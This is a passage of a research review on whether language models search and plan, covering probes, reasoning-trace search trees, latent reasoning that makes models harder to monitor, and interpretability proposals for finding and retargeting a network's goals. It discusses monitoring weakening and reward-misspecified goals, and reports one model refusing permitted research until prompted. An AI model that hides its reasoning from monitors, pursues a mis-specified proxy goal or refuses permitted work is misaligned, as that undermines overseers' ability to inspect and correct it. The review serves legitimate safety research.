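The high figures for the last word are weaker evidence of planning than they look. Replacing that word's activations in the early layers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that, whether or not it has already chosen its own rhyme. The same weakness affects much of Maar and colleagues' evidence for forward planning, because their steering at the last word typically worked best in lower layers. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results don't show whether even Gemma-3 27B adapts the words in between. They also used only five pairs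 of prompts for patching, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Still, the experiment separates two trends that a study using only probes would have failed to distinguish. Information about the coming rhyme becomes easier for a probe to read as models grow, but most of the larger models don't use it where the probe finds it.

### How far ahead, and along how many paths?

How far ahead a model plans depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much the codes for the prompt revealed about the codes for later tokens. The measure was mutual information, which is zero when neither code reveals anything about the other:

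I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

In the grammar task, the information about the model's later choices fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, it persisted. On short paths, the prompt revealed more about the second intermediate step than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal, as the tree-trained transformer did.

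The experiments also tested whether the model had considered alternatives. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared intermediate nodes. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations also held information about the other. On short paths, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy, and on longer paths 1.45 times as much.

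This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a language model holding several complete candidates at once. But the measurements are correlations, and nobody has tested whether the unused path affects the output. A model working backwards from the goal would also find both correct paths and miss the decoy, without comparing the two paths.

Models that write out their reasoning seem to plan less far ahead in their activations. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 12 kinds of problem, including whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. When a model had counted all but one of the digits, a probe still predicted the answer with only about 51% accuracy, roughly chance. After the last digit, accuracy rose to 97% in one model and 94% in the other. Until that step, the models apparently hadn't combined the remaining digit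 with the count so far.

On questions of common sense or general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer reasonably well from the first few tokens. But these early predictions were generally less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as a rough first impression rather than the result of a plan. The probe might have missed an answer stored in another format, but the sudden jump after the last digit shows that it could at least read the answer once the model had finished counting.

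### Larger models and better-trained ones

Between about 1 and 30 billion parameters, larger language models generally show more planning than smaller ones. As size increases, Qwen-3's planning features become more active and more effective, Maar and colleagues' measures of planning rise, and probes detect more information about the coming rhyme. If greater competence meant less visible search, and planning followed the same pattern, larger models should show less planning. These results therefore count against the simple version of the hypothesis, at least for models of this size.

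But this evidence covers only the early part of the capability curve. On the article task, the smallest models fail completely whenever the answer is "an", so the comparison is mostly between models that can't do the task and models that are beginning to. The four-in-a-row experiments had the same limit. The strongest current models are far more capable than Qwen-3 14B. One of them might still choose "an" by activating "accountant" first, or it might have learned to go straight from the description to the article. Nobody has run the same test on models that are well past the point of mastering the task.

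These tasks also demand very little search. To choose "an", a model has to represent one noun, such as "accountant", without comparing it to "bookkeeper". The increase in planning for single words in larger models therefore doesn't show whether they compare more or fewer alternatives.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn, so models first exhaust simpler ways of reducing their errors. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on them to plan. When a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, so the mistake doesn't stop the model from predicting "accountant" next. Reinforcement learning could create more pressure, because the model has to continue from its own words.

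*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) comes closest to following that process over time. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe, and examined copies saved throughout training. Trained models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and settings, while untrained models using the same answer format did so in at most 8%.

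Training greatly improved the models' play but barely changed what probes could read from their activations. From the start, probes could perfectly read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They could only partly read strategic facts, such as whether a player had to block or could force a win, and training changed their scores on these facts by no more than 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

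The study didn't test for lookahead, so this result doesn't show that competence can grow without more visible search. Nagar and Tan probed for facts about the current position, not for a future move or a reply to it. They also took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. If the models learned to work through possible moves in their written reasoning, these probes couldn't have detected it.

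## Search written out in the reasoning of language models

Nagar and Tan's probes couldn't have detected moves that a model works through in writing, but anyone can read those moves if the provider publishes the reasoning trace. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues used such traces to compare search in language models with search in people. They chose the four-in-a-row game from the human study of planning depth. Models have probably seen much less of it than of chess, so they are less likely to play from memory.

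### Turning reasoning into trees

Chen and colleagues had 27 models play 1,404 games against one another, four for each pair. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the 14 models with complete traces. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

GPT-5 read each trace and arranged the moves the model had considered into a tree. Suppose a model writes that it could play in a corner, or in the centre, where the opponent might answer on either side. Its tree has two replies under the centre move and none under the corner move, which gives a breadth of 2, a depth of 2 and 4 nodes. To check GPT-5's work, a person drew trees by hand for 140 traces. The two trees had the same maximum depth for 98.6% of these traces and matched completely for 75%. Most of the mismatches were small.

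The hand-drawn trees contain 800 first moves, 186 replies and 164 deeper moves. An average trace has almost six first moves but little more than one reply. Gobet's Swiss Masters considered fewer first moves and many more later moves when they thought aloud about a chess position, with about three first moves and 58 nodes.

Models that wrote larger search trees won more games, both across all 14 models and within families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers ran at two levels of reasoning effort. With the same weights, it wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher level. More written reasoning evidently improved its play, although some of the benefit may have come from reading the board more carefully. A simple program found about 18 squares named per trace, but a human annotator counted only about 6 that the model was considering as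 moves.

Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate. Depth, how far ahead it looked, added nothing once the researchers controlled for breadth. The two were correlated, so 14 models are too few to separate their effects very reliably. Still, the better players in this tournament showed more search in their writing and considered more options, which is the opposite of what the simple hypothesis predicts.

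### Written lookahead and the move played

A language model can write out a long line of play and then choose a move without using it. To find out which parts of the tree affect the choice, Chen and colleagues adapted the model that van Opheusden's team had fitted to people. The human version has to infer a hidden tree, but the language models had already written theirs out, so Chen and colleagues only had to work out how each one used its tree.

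They compared several rules. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the lines and passes the values back up, as the human model does. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move. If two moves look worth 2.3 and 1.8, but the trace mentions a reply that reduces the first to 0.3, the full-tree rule predicts the second move and the myopic rule predicts the first.

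The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough data. When the rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right in 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule in 512. A compromise rule could give deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the fitted weight was close to 0 for every model. With a more general set of board features, the weight was still 0 for ten models, but it was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. A few models may therefore use what they write about later moves to some extent.

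Incomplete trees could account for part of the myopic rule's advantage. Most first moves in the traces have no written reply, so the full-tree rule compares positions after the opponent's reply with positions where the opponent hasn't replied. A model probably writes most about the move it is most likely to choose. If it lists one strong reply to that move and none to the others, the full-tree rule will score that move lower and predict the wrong choice. Chen and colleagues confirmed with simulated players that their method can distinguish the two rules, but a language model might follow neither.

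The myopic rule can also account for the opponent's next move. Only one fitted weight predicted a model's win rate, the one measuring how heavily the model counted the opponent's threats compared with its own. After a player's move, the opponent moves next, so three opposing pieces in a row with an open end mean an immediate loss. A model that scores such positions very low avoids losing on the next ply without writing that ply down. The heuristic contains the result of a short search, as the learned values in Boige and colleagues' small games did.

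The researchers then edited the reasoning traces of three models and had each model choose again based on the remaining text. They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision, since the model could have copied its answer from them.

| Text removed, besides the final decision | Share of turns in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the largest rejected option | 0% to 1.2% |
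| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves put back | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies put back as well | 2.1% to 3.7% |

What a model writes about a move affects whether it plays that move, and the discussion of later plies adds very little. However, a paragraph that mentions only a first move may contain a verdict, such as "this square looks strong", that the model reached by looking ahead. Putting that paragraph back would also restore the result of the deeper search. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to reread its lookahead, but the lookahead may still have affected its choice.

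Even with all discussion of the chosen move removed (third row), the models chose it again in about 40% to 68% of turns. They may have derived it from the opening paragraphs, which describe the board and its threats, or computed it in the forward pass with little help from the text.

### Comparing the models with people

The average maximum depth in the traces was 1.78 plies, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Chen and colleagues conclude that human skill depends on deeper search, while the models write out some lookahead but don't act on it.

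The human depth comes from a model fitted to people's choices, while the depth for language models counts moves that appear in the text. That count omits anything a language model evaluates only in its activations, just as de Groot's notes omitted chess players' unspoken evaluations. If people had thought aloud during four-in-a-row, their spoken depth might also have been two or three plies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difference in method. A fair comparison would either fit the model used for people to the language models' played moves alone, or collect spoken reports from people.

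The contrast in how choices depend on depth is more convincing, because it doesn't rely on comparing the two averages. Tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did, but the myopic rule was better at predicting the language models' moves. In this respect the models resemble the beginners in Collins and colleagues' study, who looked one ply ahead. However, the models write out far more reasoning than a beginner goes through. Chen and colleagues suggest that people drop deliberation that doesn't help because thinking takes effort, while nothing in these models' training put similar pressure on them.

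### Token counts across generations

Newer models have been under that pressure, since developers pay for every token. Researchers count how much text the newest models produce, but haven't extracted search trees from them.

Reasoning training first made traces much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI, plotted scores on hard mathematics questions against the number of output tokens. For the model trained to reason, the score rose steadily each time the token count grew by a fixed factor.

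The amount of text needed for a given result has since dropped. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The older model needed 43 million tokens and the newer one 5 million, an almost ninefold drop in eight months. The cost fell only about threefold, so each token became roughly three times as expensive. A larger network that does more computation in each forward pass would explain this, although prices also depend on many other things.

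| Test | Models | Output tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | o4-mini, high effort (April 2025) | 43 million | About 27% |
| | GPT-5.2, low effort (December 2025) | 5 million | About 27% |
| Artificial Analysis index, whole suite | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 29 million | Lower than Opus 4.6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 58 million | Highest at the time |
| | GPT-5.2 | 130 million | Lower than Opus 4.6 |
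| Later version of the index, per task | Claude Fable 5.1 | 78,000 | 53 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 27,000 | 53 |

The index in the table is a set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 4.6, which ranked first and produced twice as much output as its predecessor. So a better model may write more than the one before it and less than a rival. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the figures for Astra. It also reports that on coding tasks Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored seven points higher. On a test of work from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its rating was about 45 Elo points lower, so some of the work it left out was probably useful.

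These averages are a poor measure of how much a model searches on tasks of a given difficulty. Artificial Analysis calculates them by dividing total tokens by the number of tasks, so they mix easy tasks with hard ones and successes with failures. A model's average could fall even if it wrote more on the hard tasks, provided it wrote much less on the easy ones.

The number of tokens a model writes doesn't measure how much it searches. One task in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) is to decide which of two symbols is more common in a list. With its reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens about a list of 101 symbols. Counting involves no candidate answers to compare, so almost none of that text was search in the narrow sense. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but the words that disappeared may have been padding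 rather than search.

### Long computation on the hardest problems

The most capable models can use very large amounts of written reasoning on problems that nobody has solved. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38.

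Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together, reading the literature, running experiments and sending one another messages. Earlier research had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible. Two of the copies took up the central idea, and one found a way to make it work after the other had rejected it too early as infeasible. Someone who read only the trace of the copy that rejected the idea would have seen a short, unsuccessful search.

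A second project, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, left a clearer record of search. Over about a week, Mythos Preview wrote a billion tokens, roughly 37,000 times what Astra uses on an average task in the index. Anthropic published the trace from the session that produced the key insight. The model proposes and rejects several mathematical transformations before it finds one that works, which it then tests by proof and experiment. This fits the narrow definition of search, with research ideas in place of moves.

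Knowledge still supported the search. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. A model that hadn't learned those tools could have searched for much longer and found nothing. Gobet and Simon described the same relationship in chess, where recognition makes a long search worthwhile.

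The cost of the HAWK attack covers reading, programming and checking as well as search, and neither project includes a weaker model for comparison. But the projects do show that a very capable model can still benefit from a huge amount of explicit search when it has no stored answer. Anthropic reports that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. For this kind of problem, the more competent models succeeded through long visible searches, where earlier models had not succeeded.

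Even at the limit of its ability, a model may write little. Mythos Preview at first refused to work on AES, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It began to look for new ideas only after a researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found a milder form of this on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, and at least one other model also wrote less. Models also switched strategy more often per thousand tokens. The simplest explanation is that they gave up on each approach sooner. Kimi K2.6, however, wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

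### How written steps can move inside a model

Training can shorten a trace directly. Developers often reward a model for correct answers and subtract a penalty for length. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. Traces of 20,000 tokens that are right 90% of the time average 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, while traces of 5,000 tokens that are right 80% of the time average 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so training favours the shorter traces. The reward is the same whether the model has dropped padding, considered fewer options or learned to do several steps in one forward pass.

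Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the effect of such a penalty, measured on tests that included AIME, a school mathematics competition. The model first improved by thinking for longer. Its reasoning then became much shorter, which Meta calls "thought compression", before lengthening again as its performance rose further. A researcher who compared copies of the model from two points in training could have found that greater competence goes with more writing or with less, depending on the points chosen.

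Meta also runs several copies of Muse Spark that reason in parallel, which improves its results without making users wait much longer. Each trace can stay short while the total amount of search rises.

A more drastic method is to remove the steps from the training examples. Suppose a model solves a problem in six written steps. Developers can train it on examples without the first step, then without the first two, and so on until only the question and the answer remain. At each stage, the model has to use its activations to compensate for the missing step. Distillation can remove all the steps at once. A reasoning model works through many problems at length, and developers train a second model on the questions and final answers alone. If the reasoning model considers six squares in four-in-a-row and settles on one, the second model's training example contains only the board and that square.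 AlphaZero's policy network learns from its tree search in much the same way.

Distillation doesn't always remove written steps. Epoch AI explains that developers often train a small model to imitate a large one's complete reasoning. The small model uses less compute per token but still writes out the search.

When the written steps disappear, the model might still carry out the same search in its layers, or it might have learned which answers go with which problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) argues that a model which has mastered a way of solving problems must have a more efficient representation of it, and treats compression as a sign of internalised skill. That is plausible for problems the model still solves, but the length of a trace alone can't show what the model has internalised.

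The number of serial steps in a forward pass also limits how much work a model can do without writing it out. In Xu and colleagues' path-tracing task, large models managed only five to seven steps without writing. *Reasoning about Reasoning* found a similar limit on problems that theory predicts are hard to solve in one pass. With reasoning off or at its minimum, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to random guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect, but its token use rose in proportion to the size of the problem. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models needed no written reasoning and didn't write more when the list got longer.

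### What models can solve without writing

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how long people need for math problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 minutes, and across models the figure had been doubling about every nine months. The human times are also estimates, which Greenblatt got by asking Opus 4.5 how long a typical AIME participant would need.

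At that rate, the best models would reach about nine minutes a year later, but one has gone well past that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested newer models for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the tests, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

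AISI and Greenblatt compared models with different groups of students, so the 40-minute figure can't be added to his trend line. The rise from 6 to 40 minutes is harder to dismiss because both figures come from the same set of tests. It means that a short trace from Astra is much weaker evidence of little computation than the same trace from an older model. Astra doesn't necessarily perform 40 minutes' worth of human steps in its layers, since it may recognise a kind of problem that students have to work out.

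Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason for the improvement. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into a forward pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also help. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports suggesting that Astra is a looped transformer. If it is, it could run more steps in a row before it writes a word.

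Other recent models still depend heavily on written reasoning. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Grok-4.20 solved 96.4% of the 2025 AIME problems with reasoning on and 10.0% with it off. On MMLU, a test made up largely of factual questions, its score fell only from 92.8% to 84.3%. With reasoning off, the model still wrote about 2,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 8,450 with reasoning on. But it solved so few of the problems that it used about 20,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with about 8,800 when it reasoned.

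### Why a trace gets shorter

A shorter trace can mean that the model searched less, that it moved the search into its activations, or that the provider withheld some of the text.

Withheld text is the easiest explanation to check. Thirteen of the 27 models in the four-in-a-row tournament returned only summaries, which tend to leave out the rejected options a researcher would need to measure breadth. But providers usually charge for hidden reasoning, so the billed token count can show how much a model wrote even when outsiders can't read it. If the visible text shrinks and the billed count doesn't, the model is still writing as much, but more of it is hidden. The comparison of Grok's two modes counts these billed tokens.

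When a model's written reasoning gets shorter, the model may be searching less or searching internally. Preventing it from writing doesn't distinguish the two, because a model that has memorised the answer and one that works it out in its layers would both still answer correctly. Logan's experiments on people suggest also changing the problems until stored answers no longer apply. A model that relied on memory should then fail unless it can write, while one that calculates internally should keep much of its accuracy, at least until the problem needs more steps than its layers allow. Researchers also have to examine the failures, because a model that gives up early leaves a short trace too.

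Astra's low token counts could have several of these causes at once. It solves much harder problems without written reasoning than earlier models did, so some of the work has probably moved into its activations. It also takes fewer turns on long tasks, which looks more like a reduction in the work itself. Public token counts can't show how much of the savings comes from each.

Researchers could have several generations of models play four-in-a-row and, for each model, compare the tree in its full trace with the planning depth that van Opheusden's method infers from its moves alone. If the written trees shrank while the inferred depth held steady or grew, the models would probably be looking ahead without writing it down. If both shrank while the models kept winning, a better heuristic would be the more likely explanation. A new heuristic could still look like greater depth under this method,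 as it could with people, so researchers would have to include positions where only a long forced sequence leads to the right move.

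## What this means for interpretability that looks for explicit optimization

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on finding search inside a network. A system that compares plans needs a rule for scoring them, and a researcher who found that rule could tell what the system was aiming for before seeing it act in a new situation. If search is harder to find in more competent systems, these proposals would fail on the systems where people most need them to work.

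### Retargeting the search

The boldest of these proposals is "Just Retarget the Search", from the subtitle of Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Suppose a company trains a network to run a parcel depot and rewards it for deliveries to the right address. During training, drivers scan every parcel they deliver, so the network might learn to aim for scans instead. Under Wentworth's proposal, researchers would find the part of the network that searches for plans and the input that sets its goal. This step alone would reveal that the network was aiming for scans. They would then find the network's own representation of a correct delivery and connect it to the search in place of the scans. The network would keep its planning skill and use it for the intended goal.

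Wentworth assumes that the network contains a retargetable search, a procedure that can take in different goals and return a reasonable plan for each. Wentworth also assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that a wide variety of cognitive systems form roughly the same high-level concepts as people do.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is only partly true, researchers have to build the alignment target from whatever concepts the network has. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a network that has no concept of a human but has concepts of feathers and of walking on two legs. Researchers could tell it to keep featherless bipeds alive, but that would include plucked chickens, so they would have to exclude chickens too. The description gets longer as the network shares fewer concepts with people.

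Wentworth claims that retargeting would completely remove the inner alignment problem, which is the risk that a network learns a different goal from the one training rewarded. He also likes its simplicity. He thinks the ways it could fail are easy to see, whereas many rival schemes only move the hard part from one black box to another. People would still have to choose the right goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expects that researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly as it formed during training, so that a misaligned system didn't emerge first.

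The method needs much better tools than researchers have. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the field is still far from most of its goals, including editing the mechanisms inside a model.

### Shah's objections

In the discussion below Wentworth's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. He considers the idea that they will a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments behind it. Like Vendrov, he considers search inefficient. A model might well consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but most of the work would be generating those plans. In the depot, a network with years of practice at increasing scans would have learned to suggest plans that produce scans. After researchers changed its goal,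 it would pick the best delivery plan from a list generated to produce scans.

In reply, Wentworth argued for general-purpose heuristics, which a system can use for many goals. Another commenter was unconvinced and pointed to the chess program Stockfish. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, its rules for judging who is winning would no longer guide the search well, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted system might therefore lose out to competitors that kept their specialised heuristics. One respondent accepted this for specialised systems but argued that general ones will pose most of the danger.

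Shah and Wentworth turned out to have been picturing different designs. Shah had in mind one big search for plans that serve a single fixed goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a system with heuristics that work only for that goal. Wentworth was thinking of a system that uses search as a subroutine, calling it repeatedly on different subproblems. Shah asked what there would be to retarget, since some other part of the system decides what each search is for. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call, the one that starts the whole process, and letting the system continue to choose its own subproblems. Shah accepted that this might work on a network built that way, though he still expected search to play a "more cursory role".

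Shah also asked whether anyone could retarget an adult human, given full access to the brain, and doubted it. Wentworth thought it was possible because people take on arbitrary goals all the time. For example, one colleague's tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he added that most people seldom use this ability and "mostly just operate out of cache". If capable networks are similar, a researcher who examined one during routine work could miss a search procedure that the network uses only occasionally.

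The Sokoban network is the closest we have to a real test case. Researchers could change its plans but found no separate goal to replace, so being able to edit a system's plans doesn't guarantee being able to edit the goal they serve.

Shah's other objection is that retargeting is all or nothing. He prefers methods that still work, if less well, with weaker interpretability tools. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if the debaters could show only whether particular neurons were active, one debater could point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. That would be useful whether or not the opponent was searching, but it wouldn't help anyone retarget a search.

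A commenter suggested a compromise: reading the target without replacing it. If researchers could see that the depot network was optimizing for scans, the company could change the training and check again. The network would learn new heuristics during retraining, which avoids Shah's worry about leftover ones, but researchers would still have to find the search.

### Why skilled search may be hard to find

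In *Searching for Search*, Kees and janus measure in bits how much a search achieves. Picking one solution from 2^N candidates takes N bits, so picking one plan from 1,024 takes 10. Suppose a chess player's concepts leave only 8 of those plans worth considering. The concepts have supplied 7 bits, and comparing the 8 plans supplies the other 3. A researcher who looked only for the comparison would miss the 7 bits from the concepts, and would miss more as the player's concepts improved.

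The remaining candidates may not look like moves or positions. Kees and janus mention the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Pins can occur all over the board and involve many different pieces. If a network considered "create a pin" as a candidate, a probe trained to find particular moves might not detect it.

A search over constraints can be hard to trace back to a goal. Almost any plan for a long journey includes getting to an airport, so a planner can do much of its work before the destination matters. A researcher who changed the destination and watched which activations changed would miss that work.

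Transformers add another difficulty because they can't reuse layers during a forward pass, so they have to learn a separate evaluator for each stage at which they evaluate candidates. Researchers might find several partial evaluators in different layers and not recognise them as parts of one search.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of the narrow tests that Kees and janus warn about, though the researchers were looking for a map rather than a search. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of squares, and trained probes to predict each square's contents from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time, while a small neural network given the same activations was right 75.7% of the time. With only the linear probe, they might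 have concluded that the model had hardly any map. But a more powerful probe can work out things that the model hasn't, so using the strongest one available isn't a complete solution.

Causal tests help establish what a network uses, but they also have problems. Kees and janus ask how anyone could make a chess network treat its king as safe without changing many related beliefs, or make a network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without destroying its arithmetic. They suggest measuring many things at once instead of designing one yes-or-no test after another, at least until researchers know which questions to ask.

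### A definition too wide to use

In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Rubi Hudson (2024) tried to define search precisely and concluded that it couldn't be done usefully. Hudson compares three methods. One generates random options, keeps the best and generates more like them. Gradient descent starts with a single option and keeps adjusting it. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. A tool that looked for several candidates side by side might find the random method but would miss gradient descent.

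Hudson's definition covers all three. He defines search as starting with sets of options, repeatedly using them to produce new sets, and finally choosing a single action. The options may be actions, outcomes or points in between. He believes this captures everything that could reasonably count as search, but calls the definition "useless" because it gives a researcher so little to look for.

A narrow definition is easier to test but excludes systems that solve the same problems differently. For example, it excludes the transformer that finds paths through trees by working backwards, which plans successfully without comparing routes.

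Hudson proposes looking for the substeps of search instead. He lists ten, including generating options, eliminating them, evaluating them, modifying them and merging several into one. Each is easier to define than search as a whole, and finding one would give researchers a starting point for finding the others. Watching the substeps develop during training could also help, since it might warn researchers that a model was close to being able to search. Researchers working on Sokoban did something like this when they found the weights that make rival directions suppress each other, which is a way of eliminating options, and followed those weights through training.

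A single substep is weak evidence of search, however. Many systems evaluate without searching, such as a thermostat that compares the temperature with its setting. Hudson also points out that some substeps are equivalent to combinations of others. For example, merging two options is the same as modifying one and eliminating the other. A researcher could therefore understand what a network did in one case and still not know how it would behave in another.

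He wrote most of the post in 2022 and had become less optimistic by the time he published it. He now thinks looking for substeps would only make a difficult project somewhat easier, and he doubts the project is worth pursuing. He argues that many kinds of search may not involve a consistent objective. If so, researchers could find the search and still not learn the system's goals.

### What a negative result is worth

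Finding no search in a network is stronger evidence that it doesn't search if the detector rarely misses search. In an example with invented numbers, researchers test 200 networks, 100 of which search. The detector gives a false alarm on 10% of the networks that don't search, so it correctly clears 90. If it catches 90% of the networks that do search, it misses 10. Then 10 of the 100 networks it clears do search, so a negative result lowers the probability of search from 50% to 10%. If the detector catches only 30%, it misses 70, and the probability falls only to 70 in 160, or 44%.

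In general, the probability of search after a negative result is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability before the test, c is the share of searching networks that the detector catches and f is the false alarm rate.

| Searching networks caught | Searching networks missed | Other networks cleared | Probability of search after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 10% |
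| 60% | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 30% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In the last row, the detector reacts to searching networks no more often than to others, so its result carries no information.

If competence makes search harder to detect, stronger networks belong further down the table. A negative result would then be weakest as evidence about the networks that could do the most harm. Positive results would remain more informative. With a 30% catch rate, the detector would flag 30 networks that search and 10 that don't, so a positive result would still raise the probability of search from 50% to 75%.

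Competence might also make search less common, which would lower the starting probability. Suppose researchers believed that only 20% of very capable networks search. A negative result from the weak detector would lower their estimate for the tested network to 16%. Nearly all the reassurance in that figure would come from what they believed before the test.

Running more tests helps if they fail independently. Three negative results from independent detectors that each catch 30% of cases would lower the probability from 50% to 32%. But three linear probes for candidate moves would tend to miss the same networks, so the second and third would add little.

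Researchers therefore need to know how often a detector finds search when it is present, and to measure this they need networks they already know to be searching. They could train networks of different strengths on tasks that can't be done without search, then record how often the detector finds it in each. The experiments on chess and Sokoban networks showed that certain tools can detect planning but didn't measure how often those tools miss it.

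### Is the absence of search reassuring?

If researchers could establish that a network doesn't search, Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* offers a tentative reason to feel safer. He suspects that a system that searches is more brittle than an equally capable one that doesn't, and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new situations. In the depot, a network searching for ways to increase scans might discover that it could have one parcel scanned a thousand times, although nothing like that happened in training. A network with only learned habits would probably keep sending out vans.

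Hudson argues that search can find extreme policies that a system never showed in training, so proof that a network doesn't search would suggest that it generalises less well. He thinks this could make deception less likely. Wentworth also allows that a system without retargetable search may not be very dangerous.

Vendrov goes further than most, suggesting that an agent trained entirely by gradient descent could be safer than a tool that writes programs, because the tool would tend, as human programmers do, to write explicit search with simple objectives. He calls these implications speculative and accepts that both search and control could be lethal at the limit of capability.

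A system may be able to pursue a goal without comparing options. Vendrov says his argument concerns only search; training could still produce goal-directed behaviour and representations of outcomes. He cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. He describes it as superhuman and thinks it very unlikely that it evaluates many possibilities before acting. If he is right, a system can defeat people at a complex strategy game without searching. Hudson says that if it is important to identify search, it is also important to identify control that imitates it.

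Arghal and colleagues showed how a learned association can make a model deviate from its assigned goal. In some grids, GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key to open a door, and it always did. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another layout with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

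Despite the pull toward keys, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door. It wrote out reasoning before it moved, so the experiment doesn't rule out that it compared routes. But a simple learned attraction to keys would explain the behaviour, and a tool that looks for search might not detect that attraction.

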